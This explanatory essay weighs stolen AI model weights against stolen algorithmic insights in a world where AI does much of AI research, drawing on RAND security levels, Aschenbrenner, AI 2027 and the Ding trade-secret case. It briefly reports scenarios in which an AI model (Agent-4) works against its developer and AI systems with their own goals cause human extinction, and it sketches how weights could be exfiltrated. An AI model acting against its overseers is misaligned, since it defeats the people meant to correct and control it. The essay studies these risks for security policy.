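# Automated AI Researchers and the Value of Stolen Model Weights

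## Model weights, algorithmic insights and AI that does research

An AI model of the kind behind Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. A developer produces the weights by running the program over enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve the output. The companies with the strongest models keep their weights secret, along with much of what their staff have learned about making models. A rival company or a foreign intelligence service might want to steal either.

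If a stolen model is a competent AI researcher, the thief can use it to work on new techniques. This complicates the usual view that stolen algorithmic insights are a bigger loss than stolen weights because they improve every model the thief builds afterwards, rather than providing just one.

### Weights and the chips that run them

Training has two phases. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, the model first learns to predict what comes next in a text by processing huge datasets, including much of the public internet. This is called pre-training. Post-training then refines the model, largely by showing it good answers and rewarding it for producing them. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

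A thief who copies the finished file pays none of that. The thief does need the model's architecture, the layout of the calculation that uses the weights, but RAND thinks an attacker might infer it from the file. The thief also needs inference compute, the computing power that runs a trained model. Producing each word takes arithmetic on billions of weights, and the chips have to keep the weights in fast memory while they work. Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, assumed a file of about two terabytes, which is a trillion weights if each takes up two bytes. A file that size would fill the memory of 25 Nvidia H100s, standard AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, and is far too large for an ordinary laptop to run.

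RAND estimated that a thief who has the chips could run a stolen model for under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for roughly 16 trillion tokens.

Most people who use these models have only query access, meaning they type into a product or send requests through a programming interface. The developer runs the model on its own machines, where it can log requests, refuse them and close accounts. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes theirs open-weight models. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, points out that there is less scope to monitor a model's use once it runs on somebody else's hardware. A thief has the same freedom as a person who downloads an open-weight model, but the developer never meant to release the stolen model. It may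 even be an internal model, which the developer's staff use but customers have never seen.

### Algorithmic insights

Building a good model takes knowledge as well as chips and data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), RAND's follow-up to its study of model weights, defines an "algorithmic insight" as any novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. The definition excludes chips, raw data, finished models and anything already public. The report sorts insights by the stage at which they apply.

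Training insights change how a developer builds the base model. DeepMind researchers reported in 2022, for example, that a developer with a fixed amount of computing power often does better to train a smaller model on more text. Post-training insights improve a model that already exists, usually at low cost. The best-known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. This did much to turn text predictors into assistants that follow instructions. Inference insights make a finished model run faster, cost less or perform better. In speculative decoding, for instance, a small, fast model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, which takes less time than having the large model write every word.

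Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, algorithmic progress halved the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, which is close to a threefold improvement each year. Over roughly the same period, developers also used about five times as much computing power each year to train their largest models. Together, the two trends increased effective computing power roughly fifteenfold each year.

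Algorithmic insights are also much smaller than model weights. Participants in the RAND workshop behind the 2026 study thought that even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Dean compares about one kilobyte of valuable secrets with the two terabytes of weights and puts the ratio at around a million, but those figures give a ratio of about two billion. Not every insight is this small, since a full training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but many of the most important ones are.

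### The research loop

AI research is mostly a loop of trial and error on computers. For example, a researcher might suspect that near-duplicate pages in the training text waste computing power. The researcher writes code to remove them, then does a trial run, training two small models that are alike except that one has seen only the cleaned text. The researcher checks whether the error fell by more than chance would produce, and whether the gain holds when the test is repeated at a larger size. Many ideas fail these checks. Researchers combine the ones that pass in a full training run, which can occupy a large share of a company's chips for weeks or months. The weaknesses of the resulting model suggest the next ideas.

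Experiment compute is the computing power used for trial runs, and outsiders easily overlook it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model cost $5.6 million in computing, but noted that this excluded earlier research and "ablation" experiments, in which researchers remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare that figure with an analysts' estimate that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware, though the hardware served all of the company's purposes.

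An automated AI researcher is an AI model, with its tools, that can do most of a human researcher's part in this loop. It proposes the change, writes the code, launches and monitors the trial runs, and interprets the results. It can also prepare a full training run. A trial run that needs a thousand chips for a day still needs them when an AI writes the code. Automated researchers also need compute that human researchers don't, because the copies of the model use inference compute to think, in addition to the compute their experiments use. A thief who needed all their chips to run a hundred copies would have none left to test the copies' ideas.

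The usual measure of AI's contribution to AI research is the research multiplier, which is how many times faster AI techniques improve with AI help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of three, a year's worth of human-only progress takes four months. These gains compound. If better techniques from human researchers alone would cut the computing power needed for a given result threefold in a year, a multiplier of two would cut it ninefold. The multiplier doesn't apply to the other source of progress, growth in computing power, which depends on building data centres and continues at its own rate.

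### What a stolen model can give its thief

Most obviously, someone who steals a model's weights can use the existing model. They can run it, train away its safeguards and adapt it to new tasks, and the developer cannot monitor or stop any of this. Much of the worry about weight theft has been about such uses, for example by a terrorist group that wants help with a weapon or a government that wants a better tool for hacking or surveillance. The benefit lasts until the thief can get better models by other means.

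Access to the weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make the model, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, and the architecture is the most likely example. Whoever runs the model also sees its reasoning traces, the intermediate text it writes while working out an answer, which developers often hide from customers. Those traces would be useful for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. But the weights carry no record of the failed experiments or the training data.

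A stolen model could also do new research, inventing techniques the developer never had. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a short brief from Multiplier, a group that runs an incubator for people entering the field, lists one such case among the outcomes to prevent: a state or company steals a model capable of recursive self-improvement (improving its own successors), gives it computing power without proper safety measures and loses control of the result. The thief gains from the model's research only if the model is good enough at research to matter and the thief has the computing power to act on its ideas. A copy of GPT-4 would have barely met the first condition, if at all. The dispute over automated AI researchers is about models that do meet it, and about how much the need for computing power would then limit a thief.

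### RAND's security levels

How hard any of this is to steal depends on the attacker. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation and matched each class to a security level, from SL1 to SL5. A developer at SL3 can probably stop attackers of class three and below.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
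| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

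Attackers' budgets rise tenfold or a hundredfold from each class to the next. Employees are in class three however little money they have, because their access makes up for it. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than a hundred operations a year of the size SL4 is meant to stop. It describes SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. All of this rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who agreed far more about what amateurs and criminals can do than about what the best state agencies can.

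That scale covered weights. On 20 July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a separate one for insights, and the levels are now usually written WSL1 to WSL5 for weight security and ISL1 to ISL5 for insight security. (Dean had already split the scale in a similar way in 2025.) Both scales use the same attacker classes, but they need different defences. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers and off employees' laptops, as RAND's benchmark requires at level two, but it can't do the same with what employees know. The insight scale relies instead on compartmentalisation, which restricts each person or system to the information needed for its own task. In a worked example at ISL3, a data specialist who needs to know how a training recipe responds to different data receives a sanitised summary and never sees the recipe.

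Each insight level includes the measures from the weight level with the same number and adds more. A company can still aim higher on one scale than the other. For example, WSL4 with ISL2 would be a reasonable choice for a company that thinks attackers are more likely to target its weights than its insights.

### The public record of theft

As of early December 2026, no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading developer's weights. The closest cases on record are leaks. RAND cites two in which a model near the frontier was permanently leaked, though the second is debatable. A Meta language model appeared online in March 2023, and the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak of one of its models in January 2024. Official accusations since then have concerned distillation, which requires query access to a model but not a stolen copy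 of its weights. In September 2026, three US agencies said that six Chinese AI firms had run large distillation campaigns against American models, as eSecurity Planet reported in *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

This silence is only weak evidence that nobody has tried or succeeded. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, and skilled intruders often stay inside a network for years before anyone notices. Several former US officials also treat the danger as serious. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in July 2026 they told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

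Courts have, however, dealt with theft by an employee. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, the Justice Department said in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account while negotiating for a senior job at one Chinese technology company and then founding another. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the trial judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that the thefts would, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft counts stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less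 than a year in prison and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network, as MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The stolen pages described the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, its networking cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but they contained no weights. RAND counts computing hardware as a separate input, so most of this material falls outside its definition of an algorithmic insight, though the software for training one model across many chips arguably falls within it. One insider with ordinary access, an attacker in RAND's third class, took about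 a year to carry the material out.

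## The argument that stealing the model means stealing the researcher

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave this argument its best-known form in 2024, in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought that a rival who stole GPT-4's weights, without the recipe for making them, would gain little. He was more worried about a theft after a developer had built an automated AI researcher and each better model had begun to speed up work on the next, a process he calls an intelligence explosion. He argued that if China stole the weights then, it could immediately put copies to work on AI research, "even if they had previously been way behind", and the United States would lose its lead. The scenario *AI 2027* includes a theft of this kind.

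Aschenbrenner cared about the lead mainly because it gives time for safety work. A country one or two years ahead can stop to check whether a new model is safe. If the lead were only a month or two, he expected both sides to race on and skip the checks.

Aschenbrenner gave algorithmic secrets priority over weights and wanted them under the strictest protection years before weights needed it. In 2024 the leading developers were running short of internet text, so they were working out techniques such as training on synthetic data and learning by trial and error, which an automated researcher would depend on. A rival who stole those techniques could build its own automated researcher, whereas the weights worth stealing did not exist yet. Aschenbrenner still wanted work on weight security to begin at once, because guarded data centres and new hardware take years to design and build.

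Aschenbrenner estimated that the secrets would be worth ten to a hundred times as much computing power to a rival, while American controls on chip exports might raise costs threefold. He extrapolated from the trend in algorithmic progress, about threefold a year, which assumes a lead of two to four years. The actual lead looks shorter. A 2026 report on automating AI research by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put the American lead in model capabilities at about eight months. At threefold a year, that lead would be worth a factor of about two. But leaks would also shorten the lead, and Aschenbrenner said secrets had been leaking all along, so IFP's estimate is stronger evidence against his numbers than against his warning about leaks.

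### The steps of the argument

Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. At the leading developer, AI models do most of the research.
2. A thief who copies the weights has exactly the same model.
3. The thief can run copies of it on their own chips, out of the developer's reach.
4. Those copies can rediscover the techniques behind the stolen model and go on to find new ones.
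5. So the weights give the thief what the stolen recipe would have given, and more.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for whether AI does most of a developer's research. A developer meets it if losing its AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. The paper came out of a two-day workshop of 20 experts, and its co-authors work at Fudan and Tsinghua universities as well as at Western institutions, so the concern is not only an American one about China. In the paper's theft scenario, attackers use stolen AI software to build stronger systems without having to assemble a talented human workforce.

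Almost nobody disputes that a copy of the weights is the same model, which makes theft very different from poaching staff. Aschenbrenner imagined a Chinese laboratory offering $100 million to a researcher who knows all the secrets. The laboratory would get one person, who can do one job at a time, and the old employer would notice the departure. A thief with the weights gets as many researchers as their chips can run, and the developer still has its own. But the weights don't include the internal code, records of past experiments and tools for launching trial runs that the developer's agents work with. The thief has to steal those as well or build substitutes.

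The argument depends mostly on the premise that the copies can do original work. If they can't, the thief has a finished model without having paid for the research behind it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, refers to this kind of loss when it warns that theft could erase years of technological advantage. The loss is serious, but the thief would have to steal again to get the next model.

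Some of the evidence that AI can do original work comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as supervisor. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and revised their approach, and they outperformed human researchers. IFP reports that the agents scored 97 per cent, while two people who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days, scored 23 per cent.

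That problem came with a score, so the agents could tell whether an idea had worked. Plenty of research has no such score, but Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that research on making models more capable usually has benchmarks and answers that a computer can check, while research on making them safe often has neither. If Lermen is right, a thief who cares only about capability gets help with the kind of research that is easiest to automate.

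The thief also starts with proof that such a model can be built, which the original developer lacked. The copies only have to find a technique that works about as well as the developer's. Sometimes the finished model gives a strong hint about the technique. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept of reasoning models as an insight that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer, while a subtle change to training may leave no visible trace. In either case the copies need experiment compute to test their guesses. People who think computing power decides the contest attack the argument on this point.

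In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the stolen copies must be more than competent, because they also have to set off an intelligence explosion for the thief. For something like that, according to Clymer and colleagues, the agents would have to reach catastrophic capabilities, such as the power to disrupt key government institutions, within about a year. They would have to do it with less than a hundred times the compute that leading developers use for training, and with help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills. Clymer and colleagues call the routes to that level of capability speculative and allow that AI may never reach it.

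A weaker form of the argument doesn't depend on runaway progress, and it is the hardest to dismiss. IFP thinks full automation might only keep AI progress going at its present rate. Even then, a country with plenty of chips and few experts would gain a research staff by stealing one file.

### A store of techniques and a source of them

Writers on weight theft often conflate two claims about what a thief gains. The first is that the thief can extract the developer's existing techniques from the weights. The second is that the thief can gain new insights by having the model do research. Evidence for one claim provides little support for the other.

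Dave Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists reasons an attacker might have, and makes the distinction without naming it. The post is a quick inventory of threats with no data, and Banerjee says it took seven minutes to dictate and an hour to polish. Banerjee is sceptical about the store, writing that stealing ordinary weights reveals the architecture "but not much else". The post gives two exceptions. The developer may have trained the model on internal documents, in which case a thief might extract trade secrets by prompting for them. Or the model may use online learning, so that its weights keep changing as it works and come to contain what it learns.

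A reader objected in the comments that developers probably don't put such material in the training data, and that prompting might not bring it out even if they did. The reader thought the file format might reveal more. Some formats save the model's architecture along with its weights, while others save only the weights, from which the architecture is harder to work out. Neither side tested its claims.

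Suppose, though, that the reader is right, and that the developer has also kept every internal document out of the training data and frozen the weights. A thief who asks the stolen model how its developer made it gets a guess based on published papers. The thief then gives a hundred copies some chips and asks them to find a cheaper way to train a model. If the copies could do that for the developer, they can do it for the thief, because the weights contain the ability to design experiments and interpret results even if they don't contain the developer's secrets. A good researcher hired from outside the industry's leading companies would start from much the same position.

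The reverse is also possible. A developer might train a rather weak model on all of its internal documents so that staff can search them more easily. Whoever stole that model would get the developer's existing recipes but could not use it to develop new ones. Its value would also fall as the field advanced, whereas a model that does research can help to build its own replacement.

A developer can filter the training data to keep secrets out of a model's weights, or keep any model trained on internal documents on a few guarded machines. It has no similar way to remove the model's ability to make new discoveries without making it worse at the research it was built to do. So if the model is a good enough researcher, the developer still has to guard the weights, even if it is confident they contain no secrets.

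Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the best recent case for the usual view that stolen insights are a bigger loss than stolen weights. They call what the thief gains from insights a "generative advantage". Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Anyone who had stolen the technique before publication would have gained no model to deploy, but could have used it to improve every language model they trained from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that insights are "the capacity to build frontier AI", while weights are a single instance of it.

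This works well as a reply to the store claim, but it doesn't answer the source claim, since a model that can do research is itself a means of building the next one. One of their own qualifications helps the case for weights. They point out that a stolen recipe is worth something only to a thief with enough compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out, and an automated researcher would supply much of the talent. Stolen insights and stolen weights would then make each other more useful, and a thief might well have both, since Banerjee suspects that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the secrets already.

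### What an unreleased research model is worth

Many of the motives Banerjee lists turn out to be weak. Russia, for example, could not make money by selling access to a stolen OpenAI model, because it lacks the chips to match OpenAI's prices. Another state might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but Banerjee doubts they would be worth that if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Activists might publish the weights on principle, but a government would be unlikely to, because it would be admitting the theft.

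The relevant motive for theft is early access to an internal model. Banerjee imagines OpenAI using a future "GPT-8" in-house to make its AI research five times faster. A thief who ran the same model could speed up their own research fivefold, which would make it far easier for a lagging country to jump ahead. If the model gave no such help, Banerjee thinks it might not be worth stealing.

Because the gains compound, a multiplier of five would turn a threefold yearly saving in computing power, achieved by human researchers alone, into a 243-fold one. A rival with no AI help would fall four months further behind every month. Stealing the model would stop the gap from widening, which could matter more than the months of work saved on the day of the theft.

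In this example, Banerjee assumes that the thief gets the full fivefold multiplier. But a research multiplier depends on the team and its chips as well as on the model. A thief with weak staff might gain more than fivefold, because the staff would have achieved so little without the model. A thief with few chips would probably gain less.

The other difficulty is that the thief already has AI models. Suppose the best model the thief can build or download would speed up their research threefold. Stealing one that speeds it up fivefold would then make their progress only two-thirds faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that closed models are more capable on average than open-weight ones, but this doesn't establish how large the difference is in research. A lead of eight months may not be worth much to a thief if research ability improves smoothly, but it would be worth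 a great deal if models went from helping researchers to replacing them in that time.

It also matters that the model is unreleased. Once a developer sells access to a model, a rival may be able to pay to use it until the developer notices and closes the account. Nobody outside the company can buy access to an internal model, so a rival has to steal it or do without.

### Where the knowledge sits when agents do the research

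Automation may also change who knows the techniques a spy would want. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that thousands of people at the leading developers had access to the most important secrets, but that only "dozens" truly needed the key implementation details of any one breakthrough. He meant this to be encouraging, since a company can vet and watch a few dozen people. When AI agents write the training code, the number could fall further, because the agents handle the exact settings and their manager may only need to know that the error fell and that the result held up at a larger size. A foreign intelligence service would then have fewer people to bribe or recruit.

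Humans may never read some of the findings. Lermen estimated that ten thousand agents, each producing a thousand tokens a second, would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand full-time staff reading 250 words a minute would get through about 100 million words a day, or roughly one ten-thousandth of the output. The estimate assumes the agents run almost without pause, and most of what they wrote would be working notes and dead ends rather than discoveries. A useful result might fit on one page that the staff could read, but they would be relying on an AI to choose that page, and the details that make a technique work might be in the text nobody read.

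When an agent finds a better training method, the finding goes into code, logs and notes on the company's servers, but not automatically into the model's weights. It enters the weights only if the developer uses online learning or trains a later model on those records. Developers have good reason to do this, because a model trained on a year of its predecessors' experiments should be a better researcher. The claim that the weights store research knowledge would then be much stronger than it is for today's models, because the weights might contain results that no employee could recount.

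If the developer doesn't do this, the thief will want the agents' records as well as the weights. Clymer and colleagues allow for this, since their security recommendation covers "critical AI software" and gives weights only as an example. They also want developers to keep understanding the safety-critical details of how their models are trained, even after agents do the training. If developers followed that advice, people would hold some of the knowledge, and spies could still get it from them.

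### Which to guard first

In December 2024, Logan Riggs posted *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?* on the forum LessWrong, a plan for when AI makes research ten times faster. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that the plan gave too little attention to security. Greenblatt wrote that a developer at that point would want SL5 protection for its weights, and "quickly after that" the same protection for its algorithmic secrets and against unauthorised use inside the company. Without the last of these, foreign agents, to use Greenblatt's example, could do weapons research with the developer's model on the developer's machines, and so would not need their own chips.

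Greenblatt ranks protecting the weights above protecting the techniques, and Aschenbrenner ranks them the other way, but they are writing about different periods. Before anyone has an automated researcher, a rival can get one only by learning how to build it, so the techniques matter more. Once one exists, a rival who steals the weights has the complete researcher. Aschenbrenner expected this change and was writing about the years before it.

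The reply had a caveat in a footnote. "Ten times" could mean that AI techniques improve ten times faster, or that the company has, in effect, ten times as much research labour, which can speed up progress much less. If a project takes ten weeks, with six spent thinking and writing code and four spent waiting for trial runs, ten times the labour cuts the six weeks to a little over half a week but leaves the waiting unchanged. The project still takes more than four and a half weeks, so it is only about twice as fast. Greenblatt accepted that security against the strongest states might not be the top priority if other bottlenecks mattered most, but thought a tenfold gain in labour was so large that SL5 would be worth having anyway. The caveat applies more strongly to a thief who has fewer chips than the developer and therefore waits longer for each result.

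It is unclear whether anyone could reach SL5, which Greenblatt took to mean that a top-priority Chinese operation would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. Another commenter, jbash, who had worked in formal security, thought that nobody could protect a file in daily use to that standard, and that companies would refuse the necessary isolation because it would more or less shut them down. jbash argued that it would be better to prepare for the consequences of a theft. The source claim makes that advice hard to follow. As Clymer and colleagues point out, a leaked AI system can go on getting more capable after the leak, so a defence prepared against the stolen model might not work against its successors.

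By 2026 the argument appeared in mainstream policy advice. IFP expects that if an American company trains a model that can fully automate AI research, foreign adversaries will probably prioritize stealing its weights, because they could use them to automate the training of their own models. IFP also says that AI companies cannot currently stop well-resourced states from stealing weights, and recommends that the government help develop SL4 and SL5 protection.

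Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, sees the same danger but goes further than Aschenbrenner, who wanted the companies locked down so that America could stay ahead. Harjas thinks the American government should not let the companies push the frontier at all until they are secure against states, because a stolen automated researcher would wipe out their lead just when they needed to use it to work on safety. The post opens with a break-in at OpenAI in July 2026, when the security start-up Hacktron took over two employees' accounts and got into the company's internal code. The break-in shows how exposed a leading developer can be, but it is better evidence that the secrets are easy to steal than that the weights are, because much of the recipe is written down in code.

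## Forecasts of weight theft during research automation

The most detailed forecast built on this argument is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. Kokotajlo, like Aschenbrenner, used to work at OpenAI. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models (Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on) gradually take over its research, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. By December, OpenBrain has a model that outperforms the best humans at every cognitive task. In the worse of the two endings, AI systems with goals of their own kill nearly everyone in 2030.

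In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, Lifland said he and his co-authors wrote down what they thought most likely on the big questions, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. The theft of a particular model in a particular month is one such detail. China steals the weights because OpenBrain's models are about to automate coding, and that motive is closer to the core of the forecast.

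Most of the numbers about theft come from the *Security Forecast* by Romeo Dean, who worked on the project part-time while studying at Harvard.

### Two scales with a deadline

Dean kept RAND's five classes of attacker but changed what a developer has to do to reach each level. To reach level three for weights (WSL3), a developer needs a 95 per cent chance of stopping a class-three attacker from stealing the weights of its best model in under two months. The other weight levels work the same way. The levels for algorithmic secrets, SSL1 to SSL5, concern the most useful 10 kilobytes of what the developer learned in the past month. The developer needs a 95 per cent chance of losing no more than one kilobyte of it, which is about 160 words of plain text.

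The weight levels are less demanding than they sound because of their two-month deadline. Greenblatt took SL5 to mean an 80 to 90 per cent chance of preventing theft for two years. If a developer at Dean's WSL5 faced twelve consecutive two-month attempts, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of success, it would have only about a 54 per cent chance of preventing theft over the same period.

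Dean expected the largest models to reach ten terabytes in April 2027, so a thief would have to move five terabytes a month to meet the deadline. That is about two megabytes a second, which a decent home internet connection could manage. The data centre in the scenario can send out about 100 gigabytes a second, so the theft would use one part in fifty thousand of its capacity.

### The path to the theft

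Dean's forecast for the leading American company runs as follows, with China's research multiplier for comparison.

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security level | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Secrets security level | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Staff with broad access to recent secrets | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
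| Of those, working for the other side | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| American research multiplier | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| Chinese research multiplier | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 200 |

Dean put companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic at level two at the end of 2024, mainly because about a thousand employees could reach the weights in their daily work and any of them might help a thief. Google, an older company, might already have been at level three. Dean expected little change in 2025, since DeepSeek's open-weight models had come close to the American leaders, leaving less of a lead to protect. In his forecast, models begin to speed up research noticeably in 2026, so a lead starts to compound. The companies respond by restricting the fast connections out of their data centres, which gets them to level three but isn't enough to stop the main Chinese intelligence agencies.

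In the story, those agencies have been collecting OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets for years, but China is still falling behind because its models are weaker researchers. By mid-2026 it is considering stealing Agent-1, which would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50 per cent. But OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security, so China might get only one chance. It waits for Agent-2, which triples OpenBrain's pace of algorithmic progress. The thieves then use an insider's administrator credentials to access about 25 servers and copy roughly 4 per cent of a three-terabyte file from each. Dean's supplement puts the largest models at eight terabytes by then. The thieves get the whole file out in under two hours, and an AI that monitors network traffic detects the transfer.

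In Dean's scenario, the theft brings in the American government, and security rises from level three (SL3) to level five (SL5) in about twelve months, ending in December 2027. At a security workshop in January 2025, Dean asked ten people how likely the government was to bring security up to SL5 within six months of learning of such a theft. They put it at 33 per cent, so Dean assumed a year. They also gave a 47 per cent chance that the government would learn of the theft within a month, and a 42 per cent chance that a data centre the size of Stargate, OpenAI's largest project, would reach SL5 before 2028. Dean adjusted both figures upwards because events move fast in the scenario. The poll is therefore weak evidence for a secure American project by the end of 2027, and if anything the respondents leaned against it.

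### What the stolen model does for China

AI 2027 treats stolen weights as a source of new research. China's research multiplier is 1.5 at the end of 2026 and 4 by April 2027, two months after it steals Agent-2. Dean's tables include no case where China steals nothing, so they don't show how much of the rise comes from the stolen weights. By August the multiplier is 10, although Agent-2 only tripled OpenBrain's pace when it was new. By then DeepCent has trained the stolen model further, and its last spy has passed on the design of Agent-3.

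OpenBrain's multiplier rises faster than China's. It is 25 in August, against 10 for China, and 1,000 in December, against 200. *AI 2027* attributes this mainly to chips. In August 2027 China has about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, while OpenBrain alone has 20 per cent. The multiplier includes the time that experiments take, so a shortage of chips lowers it. OpenBrain also finishes Agent-3 a month after the theft, which leaves China with an older automated researcher. Sabotage widens the gap further. Dean assumes that by December American cyberattacks are cutting DeepCent's multiplier by 40 per cent, while Chinese attacks are cutting OpenBrain's by 5 per cent.

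In the AI 2027 scenario, China's lag in calendar time shrinks from about six months before the theft to two months in August 2027, but its lag in techniques, measured in months of human-only research, grows. In late 2026 OpenBrain's research runs at no more than double the human-only pace, so six months of its work is worth at most a year of human-only progress. Its pace rises from 10 times the human-only rate in June 2027 to 25 times in August, so its latest two months of work are worth between 20 and 50 months.

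Still, DeepCent's two-month lag matters a great deal to the plot. In October 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers report evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop using it. The argument for continuing is that DeepCent is only two months behind, and Lifland told AXRP that the theft is why it is so close. Aschenbrenner worried that theft would reduce the time for safety work in this way, which can happen even if the thief never catches up.

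Russian spies also regularly steal American algorithmic secrets, but these do Russia little good because it has no serious AI project to use them in.

### How many people know the secrets

The staff figures in the table quantify the idea that automation concentrates knowledge. Dean counts employees with authorised access to more than a tenth of the most useful 20 kilobytes of the past 30 days. There are about 2,000 by the end of 2026, because companies are hiring quickly and have no strong reason yet to keep researchers apart. After the theft, the government presses for secrecy, and the company can divide up its staff or dismiss them because the agents do most of the work. The number falls to 300 by April, 200 by August and about 100 by the end of 2027.

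Dean assumes that 0.5 per cent of these people are leaking to China in 2024, rising to 1 per cent in 2026. The 2024 figure comes from the Manhattan Project, where roughly that proportion of the thousand most important employees were spies. That is a single project from eighty years ago, and historians can count only the spies who were eventually identified. The other support is the same ten-person poll, whose respondents gave a 51 per cent chance that a group of 200 top researchers in an American government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even after vetting, and a 32 per cent chance for a Chinese project. The American estimate implies a rate of about one person in 280, which is close to Dean's 2024 figure, so the two sources don't contradict each other.

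The last step is harder to defend. If half a per cent of staff are compromised, a group of 100 still has a 39 per cent chance of including at least one compromised person. Dean's table shows none because the forecast assumes that the last spy loses access in the cut from 200 to 100. Dean is also more cautious in the commentary than in the table, expecting SSL5 in 2028, after another three to six months of moving researchers and disconnecting networks, rather than in December 2027.

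These counts include only people. Dean mentions that an attacker could get secrets through a messaging service such as Slack without help from an insider. The agents' logs would be another route.

### Whether China could steal twice

One of the more pointed objections to the scenario is that it includes only one theft. China has insiders at OpenBrain, knows its systems and has already succeeded once, so why would it not steal Agent-3 and Agent-4 as well?

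One of the authors conceded that this was plausible and that the team had found it a toss-up. They settled on one theft partly because OpenBrain and the government could quickly make another one slower and harder, chiefly by closing the fast connections out of the data centres. Agent-3 is about ten terabytes, and the authors estimated that copying it out would take more than three months with those connections closed. They also thought that China, only two or three months behind, would gain too little from another theft to make it worthwhile.

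A commenter on a draft pointed out that the scenario has only three main models before December 2027, when security becomes good, so even two thefts would give China two of the three. Operations that take months can happen only a few times in such a year.

The argument about timing is stronger, but it depends on progress being as fast as in the scenario. If the same steps took three years, there would be more models to steal and more time to steal each, though defenders would also have longer to prepare. The argument from a small lag looks doubtful, since two months of OpenBrain's work in mid-2027 equals years of ordinary research. A shortage of chips is a better reason for China to hold back. It could run Agent-3, but with fewer copies and fewer experiments than OpenBrain.

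Upload limits may not prevent theft either. The same commenter expected China would in fact have stolen weights again, because developers seemed to be moving towards smaller models with more post-training, and compression might shrink the files further. In Dean's own table, the largest models shrink from ten terabytes in April 2027 to five in December.

### How the 2026 items have fared

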